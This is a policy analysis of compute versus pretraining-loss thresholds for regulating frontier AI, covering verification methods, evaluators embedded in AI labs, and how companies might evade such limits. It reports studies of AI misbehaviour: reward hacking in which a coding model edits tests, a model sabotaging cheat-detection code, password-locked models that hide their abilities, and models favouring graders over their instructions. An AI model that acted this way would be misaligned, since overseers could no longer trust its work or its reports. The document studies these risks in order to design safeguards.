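The developer will not want to let the weights out of its control, and the evaluator cannot reuse a test text once the developer has seen it. One solution is a locked-down computer on the developer's premises. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the text, and the computer outputs only the score. Recent Nvidia chips support "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted during processing and lets a chip sign a statement about the software it is running. The evaluator can use that statement to confirm that the machine ran the agreed test.

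Before the evaluator loads the text, the developer should publish a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. The developer then cannot replace the model undetected after seeing the test. An inspector can also use the hash months later to confirm that a stored copy is the model that was tested.

Linking the base model to the product is harder because post-training changes the weights, but the changes are usually small compared with the differences between two separately trained models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) shows that comparing two models' weights can reveal whether one was derived from the other. An inspector with access to both sets of weights could therefore confirm that a product came from the tested base model.

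No test of a declared model can rule out that the company has a better one it hasn't declared. The best evidence that it doesn't is a full account of how the company used its chips. A loss limit therefore still depends on compute records, even if the rule doesn't include a FLOP threshold.

### Forecasts and checkpoints

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that developers can estimate a large model's loss before training it by extending the scaling law from smaller runs. The law looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run.

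A forecast like this can warn a developer that a limit is near, but it is less useful for deciding which side of the limit a model will fall on. On the invented curve with a floor of 0.50, runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP give losses of about 1.50, 1.21 and 1.00, and a run of 10^26 gives 0.75. Suppose a developer wrongly assumes a floor of 0.55 and fits the curve through the smallest and largest of the three test runs. The fitted curve misses the middle run by only 0.003, so the fit looks good, but it predicts a loss of 0.76 for the large run. If the developer assumes a floor of 0.45 instead, the prediction is 0.74. Under a rule forbidding runs that reach a loss below 0.75, the developer would expect the large run to be allowed based on the first forecast but not the second.

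Developers regularly save checkpoints during training and can measure the perplexity of each one in a few minutes. An inspector could require a measurement every week, and more often as the model approaches the threshold. The final phase of pretraining usually lowers perplexity further, so the rule would have to stop the run early enough to allow for that drop, or require the developer to put a copy of the checkpoint through that phase first.

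It may also be unclear when a training run has ended. Nesov suspects from the published loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining older base models instead of always starting from scratch. Fable 5.2, for example, may be a further-trained Fable 5.0. If they do this, an inspector has to test a base model again each time the company resumes pretraining.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

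In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to their training, testing and use of models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that the evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Dario Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators. This requirement is the third of the five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

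Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, their tasks will include monitoring how the company allocates its compute. An evaluator who could check that allocation would have much of the evidence needed to find an undeclared training run.

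On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the task, which includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. These are almost exactly the materials needed for a loss check, but the assignments OpenAI describes concern alignment and safeguards, and none involves verifying a loss or a compute total.

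The terms are also narrower than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz considers the arrangement valuable but says it does not meet that pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions, although Transluce may disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo has more time, with six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers are concerned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

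Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and can report those results only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This condition would make a cap much harder to verify, because the model closest to a loss limit will often be an internal one, like the model with a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's chart. An evaluator for a shared cap would need permission to tell the other companies at least whether such a model was above or below the limit.

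METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a useful precedent for checking a model's loss without publishing it. METR could publish its main conclusions despite heavy redactions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A loss check could similarly report whether a model had crossed the threshold and keep the exact figure private, because the other parties to an agreement need the figure less than they need that answer.

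The evaluators would also have to start early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers come from a company's internal use of a model, which may begin months before customers see it, so inspectors who check a limit only at release would miss that period.

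### Open-weight models and cryptographic proofs

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. Ivanov, working outside the companies, compared 19 such models. But outside evaluators can run this test only after release, when nobody can take the weights back, and only if the developer publishes the base model. Alibaba, for example, released its largest Qwen3 model in April 2025 without the base version. The finished version's score is a poor substitute because post-training distorts it.

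Cryptography may eventually let an outsider check a closed model's perplexity score without seeing its weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to a set of weights, runs the model on the test, and produces a short file. Anyone can use the file to confirm that those weights gave that result, without learning the weights. Perplexity suits this method better than most tests do, because the model only reads a fixed text once. A test of hacking skill might require a proof covering millions of tokens of generated reasoning and every response from the target network.

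The system in Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes on one graphics chip to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's work on a passage of about 2,000 tokens. Running the model on that passage without a proof takes such a chip about half a second, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long. At that rate, proving a test of a million tokens would take about five days.

If the time grows in proportion to model size, the same test on a model with 200 billion active parameters and 2 trillion in total would cost between $4,000, if only active parameters matter, and $40,000, if all of them do, at $2 per chip-hour. Newer systems are probably faster. A company that spends $140 million on a training run could easily afford this, so the remaining difficulties are technical. Someone would have to build a system that handles models a hundred times larger and show that its rounding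 does not shift a loss by 0.01.

A proof also covers only the calculation. It can't show that the developer never trained on the text, that its products use those weights, or that it has no better model. Evaluators inside the company would still have to check these things, and they could usually run the loss test themselves while there. Proofs would be most useful between rival countries that refuse to admit each other's inspectors.

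### Evading a compute limit

A developer could split a training run so that no single site or cloud account appears to exceed the compute threshold. Training across separate sites used to be impractical because the chips exchange so much data. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small models on eight groups of machines that communicated about 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Large-scale runs are harder to divide, but a rule that counts only the chips in one building will become less reliable.

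Inspectors can look for regular data traffic between the sites and for several customers who share an owner or a payment source. They can also check the start of the loss record for signs that part of the run is missing. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has a loss of about 12, the natural logarithm of 200,000. If the first recorded loss is 1.5, somebody trained the model before the declared run began.

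A company can leave training stages out of its count more easily than it can hide chips, especially where the law is vague about generated data or fine-tuning. The best check is to add the declared total to the company's other recorded computing and compare the sum with the estimated output of its chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 of the chips described above perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the company's records of training, experiments and customer use add up to only 5 × 10^26, the missing 1.3 × 10^26 would be enough for a run above the American threshold. Some of the gap may be due to idle time or poor record-keeping, but the company should have to explain it.

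Distillation may need no concealment, because the EU's count excludes the compute that trained the larger model. A developer can also distill a competitor's model through its public service, though the competitor may notice an unusual number of similar questions from related accounts. A regulator might notice that a model is far more capable than expected from its declared compute, or that it shares another model's quirks.

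Unusually high capability for the reported compute is only weak evidence that a company underreported. A company that had found a better training method would produce the same result as one that had reported only half its training. The Claude models would have attracted suspicion for this reason, and Anthropic attributes their capability to efficiency. An inspector should respond to a surprising result by reading the training records, which can show which explanation is right.

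### Evading a loss limit

Kaplan thinks that companies could evade a loss limit much more easily than a compute limit. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the argument, a developer could change how it trains a model so that the measured loss gets worse but the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. To give a false compute total, a company would have to hide chips or falsify records of them, but it could give a false impression of loss just by making the model predict the test text badly.

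Loss depends on both what a model has learned and how well its probabilities express it. A developer can therefore evade a perplexity threshold by distorting the probabilities, which raises the loss but leaves what the model has learned nearly intact. Post-training would then repair whatever the finished product needs.

Even a small distortion of the measured loss would help a developer evade a threshold. If a model's true loss is 0.74 and its developer gets it to score 0.76, the hidden improvement is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 1.7 on the invented curve with a floor of 0.50. With a floor of 0.60, the multiple is about 2.4.

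An evaluator with the base model can check for hidden knowledge fairly simply by briefly training a copy on text similar to the test and measuring again. A model that lacks the knowledge will improve slowly, so if the loss drops sharply after very little training, the knowledge was probably there already. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested a related idea in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full ability. Their models were not built to resist further training, so a determined company might hide knowledge more effectively.

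The developer's forecast provides another check. If the developer predicted a loss of 0.74 from its small runs and the large run came out at 0.76, it should be able to explain the difference. Large runs do sometimes fall short of the forecast, but engineers normally investigate, and there would be documents about it. A company could distort the small runs as well, but this would give its own researchers misleading data. A finished model much more capable than others with the same loss would also warrant closer inspection.

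A company might instead stop pretraining just above the limit, then continue training on ordinary text but call it post-training. To detect this, the evaluator can score later versions on the sealed text too. Typical post-training seldom makes a model better at predicting general text, so if a later version has a lower loss than the declared base model, pretraining has probably continued.

Kaplan is right that a loss limit would fail if it relied only on companies' own reports. With evaluators inside the company, evasion would still take little compute but would be much harder to keep secret. Pretraining teams follow the loss closely, so many employees would have to know about the evasion, and the changes would appear in the training code. Larsen and colleagues proposed auditors who read the code and data for this reason. Kaplan also treats the weaknesses of loss as problems that a complete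 system for pacing AI would have to mitigate, which is compatible with a loss limit backed by proper inspection.

### Moving effort into reinforcement learning

A company can also obey a loss limit and still make its models more capable by other means. It could put more effort into RL or, according to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's worries, use the waiting time to look for better training methods. Kaplan considers more RL the riskier path because it may make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions.

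RL rewards a model for its score, so the model may find ways to score well that the developer did not want. For example, a coding model can change the tests instead of fixing the program. Each RL environment, meaning a task with its own scoring, is another chance to reward the wrong behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of them, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

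In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave in other ways at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

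Apollo Research says its joint research with OpenAI showed that, as RL progresses, models can increasingly put what they think the grader wants above users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A company that responded to a cap by extending its RL runs might therefore strengthen this tendency.

The evidence shows that RL can cause harmful behaviour, but it doesn't establish that a cap on pretraining would make AI more dangerous overall. Supporting Kaplan's conclusion would require comparing two equally capable models, one with a better base model and one with more RL, and finding that the second behaved worse. The science is at an early stage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative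 arguments still dominate the discussion.

The harm also seems to depend on how developers carry out RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. If flawed environments are the main cause, companies could use a pause in pretraining to repair them, but they could as easily use it to build new ones hastily.

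A second reply is that companies were moving towards RL without any cap on pretraining. Caputo described major developers turning to reasoning methods in January 2025. They already have strong commercial reasons to do as much RL as is profitable. A cap would free chips and researchers from pretraining to do more, so the relevant risk comes from the additional RL, which may be much less than the total.

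Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a fixed base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that RL made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but that the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. In *ProRL* (2025), however, Liu and colleagues found that longer RL training produced solutions that the base model never found. A loss cap would eventually limit RL as well if Yue and colleagues are closer to the truth, but if Liu and colleagues are, companies would have much more to gain from shifting their effort to RL.

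There is also a safety argument for the path Kaplan worries about, since a model that gets more of its ability from RL and less from its base model does more of its reasoning in writing. RL may give a model worse intentions but still make it easier to catch, as long as developers don't penalize it for what it writes.

Outsiders could detect a shift into RL if the share of compute spent on it rose, or if finished models improved while the loss stayed flat. Anthropic's proposed figures on compute allocation could show that rise if they separated RL from pretraining. Better evidence about the danger may come from OpenAI, where METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest RL run so far. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run, sample its checkpoints, and search for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

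## How to choose and combine triggers in a rule

A company can legally comply with a loss limit while moving its effort into RL, or stay under a compute threshold by training efficiently. Drafters can close these gaps by adding triggers, but each one adds false alarms and work for inspectors. How much of both is tolerable depends mainly on what a developer must do after crossing a threshold.

### A duty or a stop

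In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts cited in the article said the signatories wanted government help because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

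Limited jurisdiction is a much bigger problem for caps than for triggers. A duty to test delays a developer by some weeks, so a single state can impose it. A cap that binds only one developer mostly helps its competitors get ahead. A legislature that cannot reach most of the leading developers should therefore use a trigger rather than a cap.

The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) falls somewhere between a duty and a cap. Amodei writes that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this, without halting training or technical progress. The plan starts with evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Under such a plan,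 a company's next step depends on what evaluators find out about its models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

However, "enough time" does not specify a number. In November, Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic had stated a preference for capability tests without naming a concrete metric. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. One version, as 凤凰网科技 describes it, is a waiting period during which a company that has trained a model able to advance the frontier would not use it to develop stronger AI. Timing the wait does not require measuring FLOP or loss, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. As Larsen and colleagues point out, such a delay also creates an overhang, in this case of unused capability.

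### Choosing the level

A drafter can base a trigger on harm that has already happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, had a loss of 0.828 on OpenAI's scale. Adding 0.02 for measurement error would put a trigger for hacking tests at about 0.85, which would cover five of the models on OpenAI's chart, from GPT-5.5 to the internal model. This method doesn't help with dangers that nobody has seen yet, such as whatever Pachocki expects between 0.68 and 0.70.

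Caps raise a question of fairness that triggers do not. OpenAI has an internal model at 0.732. If the companies agreed on a cap equivalent to 0.75 and exempted existing models, OpenAI would keep a base model that its rivals could not build. Without the exemption, OpenAI would have to stop using the model. A cap just below 0.732 would avoid the dispute, but it would let every other company catch up with OpenAI before anyone had to stop.

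For compute, the main alternative to the American threshold of 10^26 is the lower one proposed in June in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). It would cover developers that build models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says the thresholds reflect its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that the necessary compute may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

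The spending test fills a gap in California's law. SB 53 does not require a safety framework from a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue, however large its training runs. Anthropic's version would cover such a laboratory once it spent $1 billion a year.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should pick out companies rather than models, for example by their spending on AI research. Much of the risk comes from how a company conducts its research, secures its weights and uses its models internally, and duties tied to a particular model miss some of this. A spending test also still works when training methods change.

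The $1 billion annual spending threshold works less well for smaller developers. At the rental price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a company could pay for several such runs a year and stay under the threshold. A small team that adapts somebody else's model spends far less and would also stay under it. A large company above the threshold must meet the full set of duties every year, even if it trains only mediocre models.

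Anthropic's proposal requires both a large model and a large company, which spares small developers but also exempts the dangerous ones among them.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute as a first filter because it is available early, easy to calculate and possible for outsiders to check roughly. Large runs are also expensive, so the filter would not affect most developers. Because compute is a poor measure of danger, tests of the flagged models would then help determine which precautions a developer has to take.

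*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar view. It considers compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but advises combining it with other measures for most purposes. Caputo was more sceptical in January 2025, when growing evidence suggested that pretraining was "hitting a wall". The losses of OpenAI's models in 2026 have since shown that it was not. Caputo's broader concern still applies, because a filter works only if nearly every dangerous model has to pass through it.

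A US bill defines frontier models without any compute threshold. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the bill would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the tests and reassess them periodically. The phrase "could be modified" is useful because it covers a base model that becomes dangerous only after reinforcement learning.

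But a developer cannot know whether this definition applies until somebody has tested its model, and developers publish thousands of models a year. The board would soon need a filter again to quickly exempt most of them from testing.

The savings from a filter can be large. Suppose 60 new models a year exceed 10^25 FLOP and 6 of them are dangerous. Quick tests cost $50,000 per model, catch 95 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. A full assessment costs $2 million.

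| Approach | Full assessments | Yearly cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of all 60 | 60 | $120 million | None, if the assessments are accurate |
| Quick tests first | About 11 | About $25 million | About one every three years |

These figures are invented and leave out dangerous models below 10^25 FLOP, which both approaches would miss. A drafter can reduce those misses by setting a low compute threshold, provided that crossing it requires no more than a quick test.

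### Kaplan's four measures

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would keep loss and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and the effect on AI research each cover something that loss misses. Overall capability includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss and the same capability index score could still differ in their ability to evade monitoring, which affects whether a developer would notice misbehaviour. The effect on AI research concerns the company more than any one model, so measuring it can reveal a danger that tests of individual models would miss.

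Some measures are readier for use in a rule than others. A capability index already gives a number, although developers can calculate it only after training. The effect of AI on research is much harder to measure. When METR assessed it at Anthropic in October 2026, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Such a measure can support a duty to report or explain, but it could hardly support an order to stop, because a company could dispute the reading for months.

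Anthropic has also proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would limit how companies divide their compute. In its example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Companies would log every workload and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

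A limit on this share would restrain the many small experiments that lead to better methods, which a threshold on single training runs or a loss cap would not do. But inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and much work serves both.

### Requiring one measure or all of them

A rule with two measures can apply when a model crosses either threshold or only when it crosses both. Suppose that each measure catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

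| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 90% | 10% |
| Either measure | 99% | 19% |
| Both measures | 81% | 1% |

An "either" rule suits a duty to test, and a "both" rule suits a cap, where false alarms cost far more.

Pairing compute with loss helps less than it does in the table, because in practice their errors are not independent. Both measures rank GPT-4.5 above o3, and neither reflects gains from longer reasoning. Pairing loss with a test of the finished model works better, because loss can provide a warning before RL begins and the test can measure what RL added.

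### Who may change the number

A legislature can take years to amend a statute. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society, and with procedural and judicial safeguards against overly broad discretion.

Reviewing a compute threshold once a year is probably enough while efficiency rises about threefold a year. A series of loss caps needs faster decisions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured how fast OpenAI's loss fell before and after February 2026. At the earlier rate, a drop of 0.05 would have taken more than two years, while at the later rate it takes about four months. If an agency met only once a year, companies could reach a cap before the agency had agreed on the conditions for lifting it. The statute could require an extra review whenever the best reported loss falls by a stated amount.

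The companies could also set the number themselves, at the regular meetings on safety standards that their representatives must attend under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026, as did OpenAI's president. According to Deutscher (2026), *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, it recommends internal controls that track capabilities in sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. By this account, the accord contains no threshold for compute, loss or capability. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the accord's aims.

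Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. A company in the lead stands to gain from a limit that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

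Government control does not guarantee a well-defined number either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on threshold definitions, measurement methods and the institutions that would do the assessing. The institute expects policymakers will have to supply much of the missing detail. A statute that leaves the number to an agency should at least fix the quantity to be measured, the counting rules or test set, and the procedure for changing them.

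### What happens on crossing

The consequences of crossing a threshold can range from a notice to the authorities, to testing and outside review, to a ban on release or an end to training. The weaker the evidence that crossing it indicates danger, the milder the consequence should be.

Anthropic's framework follows this principle fairly closely. A large enough company that crosses 10^25 FLOP must carry out testing, publish risk reports at least every six months and undergo regular review by an independent evaluator. A further duty depends on capability. The developer must publish a new report when a model it makes generally available is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any it has deployed before.

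One option Anthropic suggests for blocking unsafe models is to let an agency seek fines or a ban on further releases if reports are missing, the evaluator is unqualified or biased, the evaluator lacks enough time or access, or there is a finding of significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. Suggested limits on this power include barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and requiring it to go to court. These limits protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they could also leave the agency unable to act if an evaluator wrongly cleared a model.

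The US government has already restricted models without publishing a threshold. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Officials later decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide access into tiers. Restrictions based on observed capability can evidently reach the right kind of model. But developers cannot prepare for criteria they cannot see, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

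A rule that sets a cap should also say how the cap will end. Larsen and colleagues suggest that companies could lift limits gradually, so that they don't use all their stored-up methods at once. They also consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a concrete number. For the same reason, a concrete condition for lifting a cap would be harder to game than a vague one. The condition could be, for example, that outside testers fail to fool a monitoring tool in a stated number of attempts.

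A drafter should also specify how a model's falling below the threshold affects a company's legal liability. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from claims for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. By the same logic, a company should not be able to defend itself in court by showing that its model used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Three invented developers

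Anvil pretrains a very large model and adds little RL. Thrift has excellent methods and reaches a very low loss with a fifth of Anvil's compute. Graft downloads an open-weight base model, which another company trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP of RL on hacking tasks. All the losses come from the same test set.

| | Anvil | Thrift | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
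| Loss of the base model | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Capability index | 150 | 175 | 165 |
| Yearly AI revenue | $4 billion | $200 million | $30 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $80 million |
| Can take over a hardened network | No | Yes | Yes |

A good rule would catch Thrift and Graft and spare Anvil.

| Rule | Anvil | Thrift | Graft | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
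| Compute above 10^26 | False alarm | Missed | Missed | Training logs |
| Compute above 10^25, counting the downloaded model | False alarm | Caught | Caught | Training logs and the origin of the weights |
| Compute above 10^25, counting only the developer's own | False alarm | Caught | Missed | Training logs |
| Anthropic's compute and company-size tests | False alarm | Caught | Missed | Training logs and accounts |
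| Loss below 0.80 | Spared | Caught | Missed | Base model on unseen text |
| Compute above 10^26 or loss below 0.80 | False alarm | Caught | Missed | Logs and base model |
| Compute above 10^26 and loss below 0.80 | Spared | Missed | Missed | Logs and base model |
| Capability index of 160 or more | Spared | Caught | Caught | Finished model on many tests |

A compute threshold of 10^26 alone gives the worst result, since it misses both dangerous developers and flags the harmless one. If the rule also requires low loss, it no longer flags Anvil, but it still misses Thrift, whose efficiency keeps it below the compute threshold, and Graft, which meets neither condition. The index gives the best result but is available last. By the time Thrift has an index score, its model is finished and its staff may already be using it.

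A combined rule could first require only quick tests when compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, including the compute used to train any downloaded model. If loss fell below 0.80 during pretraining, the developer would have to bring in evaluators and prepare harder tests before post-training begins. The strict duties would then depend on the test results. Under this rule, Anvil pays for one round of quick tests, about $50,000 at the price assumed above. Thrift brings in evaluators early. Graft takes on the strict duties because it fails the hacking test, although its pretraining loss never set off the loss trigger.

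The loss check costs more in staff than in computing. Placing two evaluators at each of five leading laboratories would cost $4 million a year, at $400,000 per evaluator, and they could also verify the compute records. Graft needs no such team, since anyone can download its base model and measure the loss. Establishing how much compute the original developer used is harder. A regulator could publish an official estimate for each widely used open model, so companies like Graft would not have to guess.

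The rule still has a gap. If Graft had started from a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and added 1.5 × 10^24 of RL, its total would be below 10^25 and nobody would test it. Lowering the threshold would require testing many more harmless models. It would probably be cheaper to let officials designate individual models, as the EU does, and to act on reports from people who notice what such a model can do.

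### When to prefer compute, perplexity, both or neither

A compute threshold is the better choice for a general law, where the drafter does not know in advance which companies the law will cover and most of them have no evaluators on site. It is also better for agreements between countries that refuse to admit each other's inspectors, since measuring a model's loss requires access to the model. In either case, crossing the threshold should lead to tests or reports. The compute total should include reinforcement learning and the compute used to train any downloaded model the developer builds on, and someone must be able to lower the threshold every year or so.

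Perplexity suits an agreement among a few leading developers that already admit evaluators and accept a common test set. It makes most sense when the concern is that better base models will reason without writing anything down, or that pretraining research is speeding up. It is preferable to compute for capping pretraining, because better methods do not weaken the cap. A drafter who chooses it needs a fallback for models that do not predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company might switch to another training objective, and it would then be unclear whether the company was evading the limit.

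Using both triggers is worthwhile if a low compute threshold determines who must keep records and run quick tests, and a loss threshold determines when evaluators should prepare for a stronger model. The additional cost is modest because inspectors need compute records to enforce a loss limit anyway. Using both makes much less sense for a small regulator that could spend the same money on testing finished models.

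Neither a perplexity threshold nor a compute threshold should decide the outcome when a direct test of the danger exists and costs little, as with hacking, or when the danger depends on specific knowledge, as with biological weapons. Both are of little use against a company that advances through reinforcement learning on an existing base model. If the drafter's main concern is AI that improves AI, the rule can address the research process directly by limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities research, or how soon a company may use a new model to help develop its successor.
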